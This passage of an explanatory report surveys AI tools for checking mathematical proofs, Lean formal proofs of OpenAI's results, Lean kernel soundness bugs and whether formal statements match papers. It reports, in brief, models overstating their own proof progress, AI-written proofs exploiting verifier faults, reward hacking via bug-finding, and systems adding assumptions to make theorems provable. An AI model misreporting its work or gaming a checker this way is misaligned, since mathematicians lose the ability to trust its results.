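For real research papers, the group switched to leading commercial models. They ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers held after revision. OSVerify also found mistakes in papers that mathematicians had submitted to or published in leading journals.

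Like the pilots of Google's tool, these cases don't give a detection rate, and Nie and colleagues don't say how many wrong reports there were alongside the right ones. The outcome also suggests that the list of errors is more useful than the verdict for research papers. If the validator rated these mistakes as substantial, using OSVerify as a filter would have rejected 11 papers whose main results are right.

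The most detailed case is *On the Manin Constant* by Chi, Liu and Nie (2026). (This is Ping Nie, not the Fan Nie who co-led the OSVerify work.) An elliptic curve is defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. If the equation's coefficients are rational, another kind of curve, called a modular curve, can be mapped to it. The Manin constant is a number that describes how this map scales a standard quantity on the two curves. More than 50 years ago, Yuri Manin conjectured that the constant is always 1 or −1 for a suitably chosen curve in each family. Chi, Liu and Nie proved this conjecture, with AI models producing most of the argument.

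The models' reports of their own progress were unreliable. Early on, they reported a proof of the full conjecture, but the mathematicians found that it proved only a weaker statement. Later, Chi ran 12 separate checks of a nearly finished proof with Codex 6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and all 12 reported no mistakes. Liu then ran OSVerify with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Codex 6-Astra. OSVerify found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rationals. The claim presumably fails because such a curve can itself have coefficients that aren't rational. The mistake affected three places in the paper, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A second run, with GPT-6 Astra, found nothing more.

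Nie and colleagues present this as a success for their method, and it probably is, but GPT-5.6 Sol might have caught the mistake without OSVerify. The 12 failed checks all used other models, and Chi and colleagues don't report a plain check with GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu also co-wrote both papers, so this wasn't an independent trial.

OSVerify can also work inside a program that searches for proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that such a program stores lemmas and builds on them, so a weak checker lets false lemmas accumulate and ruin the run. With OSVerify as its checker, one such program proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that links several areas of number theory and geometry. Human experts confirmed the proofs. Given only the statement of the Manin conjecture, the same program also reproduced essentially the published proof.

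### A simpler checker for published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much simpler program that also proposed errors and then tested each one. GPT-5 listed the objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and tables that contradict the text. A second GPT-5 call then checked each reported mistake and removed the false alarms. The program used no splitting, repeated voting or adjustable threshold, and checking a paper cost less than $0.50.

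The checker examined 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR and reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in the mathematics. At NeurIPS the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain part of the increase, but the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

The researchers examined all 316 reports from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). That is far above o3's precision on SPOT, but here people judged every report, and minor mistakes counted too. Each of the 60 papers had at least one report that the checker rated potentially serious, so they were not a random sample. The people who judged the reports had also helped build the checker.

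Most of the 263 confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers considered 86 potentially substantive, and the checker had marked 62 of those as such. One was in a paper on optimal control that compared a policy that always chooses one particular action with a policy that chooses at random from a continuous range. The proof needed the ratio of their probability densities to be bounded, but the first policy has no density, so the ratio doesn't exist. Peer reviewers had missed the mistake, which invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

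Many of the false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error. Another false alarm occurred when the checker rejected a correct definition because the paper used the letter z for something that usually has another name.

The second call can only remove reports, so it doesn't help with errors that the first call missed. In a separate test, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of the mistakes. They therefore treat their count as a conservative estimate.

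### Rewriting the proof in self-contained blocks

OSVerify splits the proof where the text allows, without rewriting it. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) first have a model rewrite the proof as a series of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary mathematical language. A model then checks each block, taking the results of earlier blocks as given. A final model, the calibrator, reads all the reported errors and decides which ones count.

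The format makes it easier to see when a step in a proof relies on something that hasn't been proved. In one AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early step shows that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later step treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two steps are far apart in the original solution, but the rewritten version includes the first as a premise in the same block as the second, and the model detected the mismatch.

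Barkallah and colleagues compared the block method with a model that judges the original proof directly. On Hard2Verify, both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the block method produced 28% fewer false alarms per proof. They also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors later corrected. The block method found more of these errors than the direct judge did, but it still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. The scoring was lenient, because a report only had to name the right place, such as "Lemma 4.1", and not the right reason.

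A stricter test also required each report to give the right reason for the error. It used 16 solutions to First Proof problems, in which human referees had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the direct judge, a difference of only about three errors. About 77% of each method's reports were correct. More runs raised the block method's share of errors found to 71% but barely helped the direct judge.

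In other tests on Hard2Verify, OSVerify did worse than the direct judge without the calibrator to judge which reports were real. Checking the blocks separately produces many objections, some of which are only artefacts of the rewriting. Judging the original steps one by one, without rewriting them, took about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as the direct judge found in one. But rewriting the proof helped even when a model then judged the new version in a single call, so stating clearly what each step assumes seems to help in itself.

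When a model rewrites a proof, it may repair a flawed step without saying so, and the checker will then pass an argument that the author never made. The model is told not to make repairs, and another model call compares each block with the original. Leaving out this comparison made the results only slightly worse, so silent repairs were probably not a large problem on competition proofs. They may be more common in research papers, where authors leave more for the reader to fill in.

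Nie and colleagues combined the two methods on Hard2Verify, using the block method to propose errors and OSVerify's validator to test them, all with gpt-oss-120b. With false rejections limited to 5%, the combination rejected 94.4% of the invalid solutions, compared with 89.6% for the block method with ordinary voting and 84.7% for OSVerify with its own proposer. With no false rejections allowed, the combination rejected 92.6%, while the block method with voting rejected none.

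## Lean proofs for OpenAI's mathematical results

Rewriting a proof in self-contained blocks makes its assumptions easier to see, but a language model still checks whether each block is sound. In Lean, a small program does the checking by fixed rules, which requires someone to spell out every step in code. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

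Language models took over much of this work in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. OpenAI had published Lean proofs of ten sets of new results in August. Mathematicians also examined those results by hand, which makes them a good case for studying what a Lean check adds.

### How Lean checks a proof

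A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and the proof is a piece of code called the proof term. The three lines below prove that if two claims P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold.

| Line of Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `theorem swap (P Q : Prop) :` | This theorem, named "swap", is about any two claims P and Q. |
| `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=` | If P and Q hold, then Q and P hold. The proof follows. |
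| `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩` | Take any proof h of "P and Q", and put its second half first and its first half second. |

Every object in Lean has a type, and a proof of a claim is an object whose type is that claim. In the third line, h.right is a proof of Q and h.left is a proof of P, so together they form a proof of "Q and P", as the second line requires. In the opposite order, they would form a proof of "P and Q", and Lean would reject the file. Lean's kernel compares the proof's type with the claim, and the result doesn't depend on what P and Q mean or how the paper is worded.

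Proof terms for real theorems are usually far too long to write by hand, so people and AI models write short commands, and Lean's elaborator builds the proof term from them. Lean users explain in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) opened, that the elaborator has bugs, but these should do no harm because the kernel checks the finished term.

A proof can also use theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which contains nearly 300,000. To apply one, the author has to prove each of its hypotheses. The kernel therefore rejects a proof that relies on a slightly too weak lemma or uses an inequality in the wrong direction, errors that a referee may miss.

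Authors who haven't yet proved a step can write "sorry" in its place. Lean accepts it with a warning, so they can work on the rest of the proof. If the third line of the example were just "sorry", the file would compile without proving anything. A "sorry" in one lemma leaves a gap in every theorem that uses that lemma.

Proofs also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The technology company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that Mathlib uses three standard ones. One makes two claims equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same object, and the third (the axiom of choice) picks an element from any nonempty collection. An author can add more axioms, even the theorem to be proved. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any remaining "sorry".

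If a proof passes, the list contains only the standard axioms, and the kernel works correctly, then the formal statement follows from those axioms under the definitions in the Lean files. The check doesn't establish that the formal statement means the same as the paper's theorem. It also doesn't verify the printed argument, since the Lean proof may take a different route, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. A failed check doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the author may have left out a step.

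Even so, a proof that passes Lean's check saves human reviewers a great deal of work. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that expert review can't keep up with AI-generated arguments, and that with Lean, humans only have to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem.

### Ten chapters of new results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten long-standing open problems (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the arguments using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the 249-page manuscript with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

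All ten chapters therefore had Lean proofs. According to noze, the ten main files contained no "sorry", no added axioms and no steps that relied on Lean's compiler. An accompanying file listed the twelve main formal statements and their axioms so that readers could see what to compare with the manuscript. It also gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI agents had done the reviewing.

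OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026*. That number would matter a great deal if an LLM judged the proofs. Suppose the model attempted 1,000 problems and solved ten, and the judge wrongly accepted 2% of the flawed proofs. About 20 wrong results would then pass along with the ten right ones. A kernel that accepts no flawed proofs would pass only the ten, however many attempts failed.

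People began reading the proofs in earnest after the announcement. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compiles 18 assessments of individual chapters and looks at what other mathematicians had since done with the results.

| Chapter | Result | Assessments | Later work by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tighter limits on sphere packing in high dimensions | 2 | – |
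| 2 | Tighter limits on the size of error-correcting codes | 2 | – |
| 3 | A group that is not "sofic" (roughly, one that finite permutations cannot approximate) | 2 | Two papers construct more such groups |
| 4 | Counterexamples to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | A separate counterexample |
| 5 | Lower bounds on the work needed to compute the permanent of a matrix | 3 | – |
| 6 | Parallel repetition for quantum games | 1 | – |
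| 7 | Hardness of approximating the closest vector problem | 2 | A stronger hardness theorem |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | A description of the cases of equality |
| 9 | A lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 | – |
| 10 | Counterexamples to two conjectures about graphs | 2 | – |

None of the assessments reports a confirmed, substantive error in a main result that still stands. But they vary in depth, and three chapters had only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the assessments they summarise, so their audit is not independent.

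The main reservation came from one of Chapter 8's two reviewers, who asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check fully, but who had no counterexample. This is compatible with the Lean proof, because the kernel checked the formal version of the theorem, while the reviewer was judging whether a person could verify the printed proof.

The later work is the best evidence that doesn't depend on Lean. Chapter 7 is about finding the point of a regular lattice that is closest to a given point. OpenAI's theorem is that it's hard even to get within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance, where n is the dimension. A later paper by Song raises this factor to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's. For Chapter 4, Zhou independently found a pair of groups that refutes Connes's conjecture,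 so the refutation no longer depends on OpenAI's proof. Zhou's result doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of such groups. Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so this work is independent of OpenAI's project but not of its models.

### The missing bar in Chapter 6

The audit of Chapter 6 shows that a human objection can fail too. The chapter is about games in which a referee questions two players who can't communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. OpenAI's theorem implies that if their best strategy wins a single game 90% of the time, their chance of winning n copies at once falls exponentially as n grows. This needs proof because the players receive all the questions together and can coordinate their answers across copies. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least at a polynomial rate, which is slower.

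One lemma in the proof concerns a set D of copies that the players may already have won. Write W_D for the event that they win every copy in D, and W_i for winning copy i. A bar over an event means that it doesn't happen. The manuscript's condition is

(1/(n − |D|)) × Σ P(W̄_i | W_D) > δ

where the sum runs over the copies outside D. In words, if the players have won every copy in D, their average chance of losing one of the others is more than δ.

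In that case, there must be some copy that they have a more than δ chance of losing. Adding this copy to D multiplies the probability of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ. If the condition continues to hold, repeating the step k times brings the probability below (1 − δ)ᵏ, which decays exponentially in k.

Sienicki and Sienicki initially reported that this condition was the wrong way round. They had worked from text that a program had extracted from the PDF without the bar, so the condition appeared to concern the average chance of winning. That version would not support the argument, since players certain to win every copy would satisfy it and their probability of winning would never fall. The objection was sound for the altered formula, but the manuscript had the right one, and they withdrew the objection in a revised audit in late August.

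The AI checker that Bianchi and colleagues built also raised false alarms because of symbols lost from PDFs. The Lean proof could not have directly settled whether the auditors' objection was correct, because a printed lemma can contain an error that its formal counterpart doesn't. But the proof made a fatal flaw in the theorem unlikely, which gave the auditors a good reason to recheck their objection against the original page.

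Yuen (2026), *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, treats the Lean version as one reason to presume that OpenAI's proof is correct. OpenAI had sent Yuen the write-up a couple of days before the announcement, but he hadn't had time to read it. He thought checking the calculations might take him an afternoon. He still lacked an explanation of why the approach made sense or what else it could prove. He also complained that the write-up dwelt on routine preliminaries and introduced the crucial idea without comment.

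### Uncredited work

Some mathematicians had a different complaint, about credit. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, argued that OpenAI's sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, but presented that argument as new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he called this a sign of research misconduct.

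The non-sofic group result had a milder problem. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, but OpenAI's announcement had claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI has since changed the wording of the announcement. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

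OpenAI's AI-generated disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture in May 2026 had also failed to credit very similar ideas in the literature, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

These complaints are about missing credit, not about whether the theorems are true. Lean can't detect missing credit because its kernel accepts any valid proof, whether the argument is borrowed or original. Most citation checks wouldn't find it either. Skepthical, for example, checks only papers already in the reference list. Finding missing credit takes a literature search or, as here, a reader who recognises the idea.

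### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's next large release was much harder for people to read through. On October 6, it published 722 mathematics papers, well over half of them without Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in five.

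A more consequential result followed on October 26, when OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms reduced this to 2^(cn) for smaller constants c, but under ETH, c could never get arbitrarily close to zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) gives a short introduction.

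Anthropic published its own refutation at the same time. Its algorithm runs in time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which contradicts the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and still about 0.13n when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

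The algorithms are of no practical use. *Lowered crossover points* estimates that methods of Anthropic's kind gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). A machine check of the proof was especially valuable because no test on a computer could have shown that such an algorithm has the claimed running time.

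OpenAI published a Lean proof with its manuscript. Szeider compared the formal statement with the paper and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still subexponential, so the Lean proof certifies that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, but not the paper's stronger bound.

Formal proofs in this field had been rare. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow attributed this to the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one, which he suspected was very large for computational complexity. A reader replied that the factor was around 1,000 in three AI-assisted formalizations of results about Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a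 computer. At that rate, a ten-page argument needs 10,000 pages of code, which an AI model can write but few people would.

The refutation did not depend on Lean for long, because researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published one that they describe as elementary. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites it alongside the two company papers. A simpler proof lets specialists check the result themselves and see why it holds.

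Complexity theorists have already begun to replace ETH, which hundreds of published results, perhaps thousands, assumed to show that other problems are hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose using a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), such as 2^(n^0.99), for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't refute the weaker assumption. It is hard to say how much of the field's confidence came from Lean, because Anthropic's separate refutation and the simpler proofs arrived so quickly.

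### Faults in Lean itself

A Lean proof shifts trust from the author to the software. Readers then have to trust Lean's kernel and the axioms the proof uses. If the proof runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result as true, they also have to trust Lean's compiler. This is much faster than having the kernel check each step, but it makes the proof depend on far more code.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug (a fault that lets a false theorem pass) in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. In the summer of 2026, people found several in the kernel of its successor, Lean 4, some with the help of AI.

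Two safeguards go beyond listing the axioms. Comparator, a program from Lean's developers, is designed for proofs from untrusted sources. The user supplies a trusted version of the theorem's statement and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks whether the submission proves that statement using only those axioms. Independent kernels, such as nanoda and lean4lean, recheck the proof with separately written code. The table shows how these safeguards performed against five faults.

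| Fault | Location | How the safeguards fared |
|---|---|---|
| Found in 2025 in proofs by an AI model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | A proof-writing command | The axiom list reveals the gap |
| Fixed on July 22, 2026 | Kernel | Comparator is not affected |
| Fixed on July 28, 2026 | Kernel | Comparator can miss it, but nanoda does not share it |
| Another kernel fault, since fixed | Kernel | nanoda accepted the false proof too, but lean4lean probably would not |
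| Disclosed in September 2026 | Compiled code | The axiom list shows an extra axiom |

The programmer Patrick Hulin found the fault of July 22 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). An apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, revealed the fault fixed on July 28. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry". Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report, according to their own account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

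The September fault came from outside the kernel. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool, and demonstrated it with a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair five days later. A reader who followed Lean's guidance on validating proofs would have listed the proof's axioms and noticed one showing that it relied on the compiler.

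Independent kernels reduce the risk but don't remove it. Like the models on a panel, kernels can share mistakes, and nanoda had at least one in common with Lean's own kernel. A single proof may also exploit different faults in two kernels. Lean's release notes for July 28 describe a demonstration by Kumar in which one proof did this, using a fault in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. But once someone finds a fault in a kernel, its developers can fix it for every future check, whereas nobody can fix a language model's blind spot for a false lemma so cleanly.

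One reader of Fortnow's post, after talking to better-informed people, concluded that Lean's bugs are rare enough to appear only in examples built to exploit them, and that a wrongly written statement is the more likely problem. Another thought that a swarm of AI agents might well find and use such a bug. The DeepSeek case gives some support to the second view. Training that rewards a model whenever its proof passes also rewards it for finding such a bug, even if nobody intended to cheat.

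The files for OpenAI's ten proofs, released in August, specified Lean 4.32.0, which came out before both July fixes. Nothing suggests that the proofs exploit either fault, but the original check alone can't rule that out. The later mathematical work supports several of the results. Rerunning the proofs with a newer version of Lean and an independent kernel would give much stronger assurance.

Rerunning a check can be hard for one person. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of his system, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

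### Karagila's refusal

Some mathematicians don't accept Lean code from AI as a reason to believe a theorem. The best-known objection comes from the set theorist Asaf Karagila. OpenAI's October papers included a proof that the partition principle does not imply the axiom of choice. Under this principle, if one set maps onto another, there is also a one-to-one map from the second into the first. Karagila is well known for his interest in this problem and had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution.

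Karagila criticised the paper and wrote that he had not read its Lean proof and did not intend to. Some people replied that this was reason enough to disregard everything else he had said about the paper. He responded on October 10 with a post titled "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI" (Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*).

His critics were asking for the wrong thing, because the proof is the only part of a Lean file that nobody needs to read. The kernel checks it, and a person reading thousands of lines of AI-written code would add little. A sceptic should examine the formal statement, its definitions and the list of axioms, then run the check or find someone trustworthy who has. Someone who skips these steps has no good basis for accepting the theorem, but they shouldn't reject it just because they haven't read the proof.

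In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, takes a position between the two sides. He believes claims that Lean has verified but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Mathematicians often fall short of this high standard when they cite a theorem from a journal without working through its proof. Lean is a better authority than a referee on the narrow question of whether a formal statement follows from its axioms.

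The dispute is also about what mathematicians want from a proof. Fortnow observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Karagila reported in November that most of the people he had talked to were in no rush to read OpenAI's papers, and that mathematicians were debating whether to decipher them at all. If nobody deciphers them, the field may learn very little from the theorems, even if they are reliable.

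A reader of Fortnow's post worried that people who don't know Lean can now have an AI write Lean code but can't tell what they have formalized, and that one wrong definition can make the whole exercise worthless.

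## Whether the formal statement matches the paper: translating research into Lean

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement, including every definition it uses, means the same as the paper's theorem. A match between the two is called statement fidelity. It matters more now that language models autoformalize whole papers, translating their definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean.

### How a correct proof can certify the wrong theorem

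Suppose a paper studies functions on a bounded region and assumes that their slopes stay between −10 and 10. It also assumes that the functions are strongly convex, so that the slopes at any two points x and y differ by at least |x − y|. A model translates this into Lean but leaves out "on a bounded region", so the formal statement applies both conditions to the whole number line. No function can satisfy both there, because the slopes at 0 and 21 would have to differ by at least 21, but two numbers between −10 and 10 differ by at most 20.

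Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion about these functions, because anything follows from contradictory hypotheses. For example, one could prove both that an algorithm finds their minimum in a single step and that it never does. Neither proof would contain "sorry" or extra axioms. A good safeguard is to ask for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses and have Lean check it.

A statement can also be wrong because of the kind of number it uses. The equation a − b + b = a is true of integers but can fail for Lean's natural numbers, where a subtraction that would go below zero gives 0.

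| Numbers | 2 − 3 | 2 − 3 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | −1 | 2 |
| Lean's natural numbers | 0 | 3 |

The equation is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, and no proof of it will pass. That mistake is fairly harmless, because a failed proof makes people look at the statement again. It is worse when a mistranslation makes a false claim provable. If a translator represents a firm's revenue and costs as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that revenue minus costs is never negative.

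Definitions are another risk. A theorem may state that some quantity is "convex" and take the definition from a library file. If that definition is so loose that every function qualifies, the theorem looks right but establishes nothing about the quantity.

A translation can also assume a lemma that it ought to prove. Kevin Buzzard describes an example in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July 2026 post on the Xena blog. In May, the company Logical Intelligence formalized OpenAI's new disproof of an Erdős conjecture. Its Lean theorem was that the counterexample follows from a deep result in number theory, which takes more than 100 pages to prove. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used the model Sol to remove the assumption, which took three weeks and 1.2 million lines of code. Anyone who read the first theorem could see what it assumed, but a similar assumption is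 easy to miss in a list of 20 technical hypotheses.

In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" written by an AI without expert supervision can be worthless, although he thinks a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence when people use it correctly. The AI may add axioms or use Lean's programming features maliciously. A subtle error in the statement may also let the AI prove the claim on a technicality, which Tao considers a particular risk if an AI wrote the statement too. Checking the list of axioms reveals any added axioms, but it doesn't catch an error in the statement. Comparator doesn't either, because it needs a trusted statement to start from.

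### A counterexample checked in five minutes

Checking whether a formal statement matches the paper can be very quick. In any finite group with n elements, combining an element with itself n times gives the identity. About 60 years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of finite group schemes, which are similar objects defined by polynomial equations. On July 11, 2026, a colleague told Buzzard that Sol had found a counterexample, and sent a 12-page PDF.

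Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean file written by Anthropic's Fable. He first scanned the file for code that might damage his computer. He then checked that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the proof compiled. All this took less than five minutes. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 in which the rule fails.

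Buzzard's check was quick because the file described group schemes as Hopf algebras, which Mathlib already defines, and mathematicians trust that definition. He only had to read the statement. If the file had defined Hopf algebras itself, he would have had to check that definition too, however short the proof was. How hard it is to judge whether a formal statement matches the paper depends mostly on how many new definitions the statement needs beyond those in a trusted library.

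### Translating whole papers

A research paper has dozens of statements and often introduces its own definitions. Three systems from 2026 translate entire papers. Each splits the paper into definitions and results, draws a graph of their dependencies, writes the statements in Lean and then works on the proofs.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a system for formalizing research in economics and computation, such as work on auctions, elections and matching markets. It is for researchers who don't know Lean, and Garg wrote none of its Lean code. Its rules require a short file containing only the source paper's definitions and theorem statements, in their original order, so that a human checker can ignore the proofs. Scripts search for any remaining "sorry". The final report must list every assumption that the source paper did not make, and a paper counts as only partly formalized if one of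 its theorems still depends on an unproved outside result.

EconCSLib then checks the statements with language models. One model translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, so it can't fill in what the author meant. A second model compares this back-translation with the original statement. Another audit covers how the statements fit together, because in early runs the meaning of a concept changed from one statement to the next. Authors can also compare the paper's wording, the Lean code and the back-translation on one screen and mark whether they match.

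*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system and tests it on 20 papers in mathematical optimization. One model run writes each formal statement, a second checks its meaning, and a third repairs it until it passes the check. The system then freezes the statement while other runs work on the proof. If those runs keep failing and conclude that an assumption is missing, the system may add one. This is sometimes right, since papers do leave assumptions out, but it also lets the system make a hard theorem easier by assuming part of it.

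*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that leaves such choices to the paper's author. Before writing any Lean, it reviews each statement in ordinary language. It may call a result wrong only if it finds a counterexample within the paper's setting. If a statement has two sensible readings and the text doesn't settle which is meant, the system stops and asks the author. It also asks before any repair that would substantially change a main result. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for most of the work and Claude Opus for a second review, so a model from another company checks what the first one wrote.

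| | EconCSLib | Paper2Lean | PaperFormalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 24, of which 14 complete ones are Garg's own | 20 by other researchers | 3 by its developers |
| Outcome | 20 complete, 4 partial | All 20 compile without "sorry" | All 7, all 12 and 20 of 29 results proved, some after revision |
| Cost or effort | About a week's quota on a $200-a-month plan per paper | About 111 million tokens per paper, then expert repairs | Author's decisions throughout the run |
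| Left as assumptions | Missing background results, in the partial papers | Steps of some proofs, until experts repaired them | Results cited from other papers |
| Who judged fidelity | Language models, and a person for 10 statements | Four experts, two for each paper | Language models and the authors |

Subscription prices leave out much of the cost. At OpenAI's ordinary rates, the first 13 EconCSLib papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000. The system also needed a lot of steering at first. Garg sent the models more than 2,000 prompts in about six weeks, although many only said to keep going. In one case, the model wrote long stretches of proof to handle a possible zero denominator because it had missed that the paper's assumptions ruled this out.

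### What people found when they compared the statements

Paper2Lean had the most thorough human check. Four optimization experts, all experienced in Lean, compared the statements with the papers, with two experts examining each paper. They judged 473 of 494 statements faithful, or 95.7%. (The counts for the individual papers add up to 24 unfaithful statements out of 497.) Every unfaithful statement had a complete proof that Lean accepted.

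Only about one statement in 23 was wrong, but seven of the 20 papers contained at least one wrong statement. The second figure would matter more to a conference that accepted Lean proofs in place of refereeing.

One simple error involved a remark in a 2015 paper by Abbas and Attouch that a moving point approaches its limit in a strong sense if a certain condition, the Kadec–Klee property, holds. The Lean version left out the moving point and both assumed and concluded the Kadec–Klee property. Its proof was the single word "id", the function that returns its input. The paper had justified the remark only with "by a similar argument", and the model that checked meanings passed the translation.

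Another error was much harder to see because the conclusion was right. In a 2023 theorem, Adly and Attouch show that the speed of a moving point never increases and falls to zero faster than 1/t as time t grows. The Lean version had the same conclusion, but it assumed that the velocity tends to zero, along with several other facts that Adly and Attouch derive in their proof. The repaired version no longer assumes these facts.

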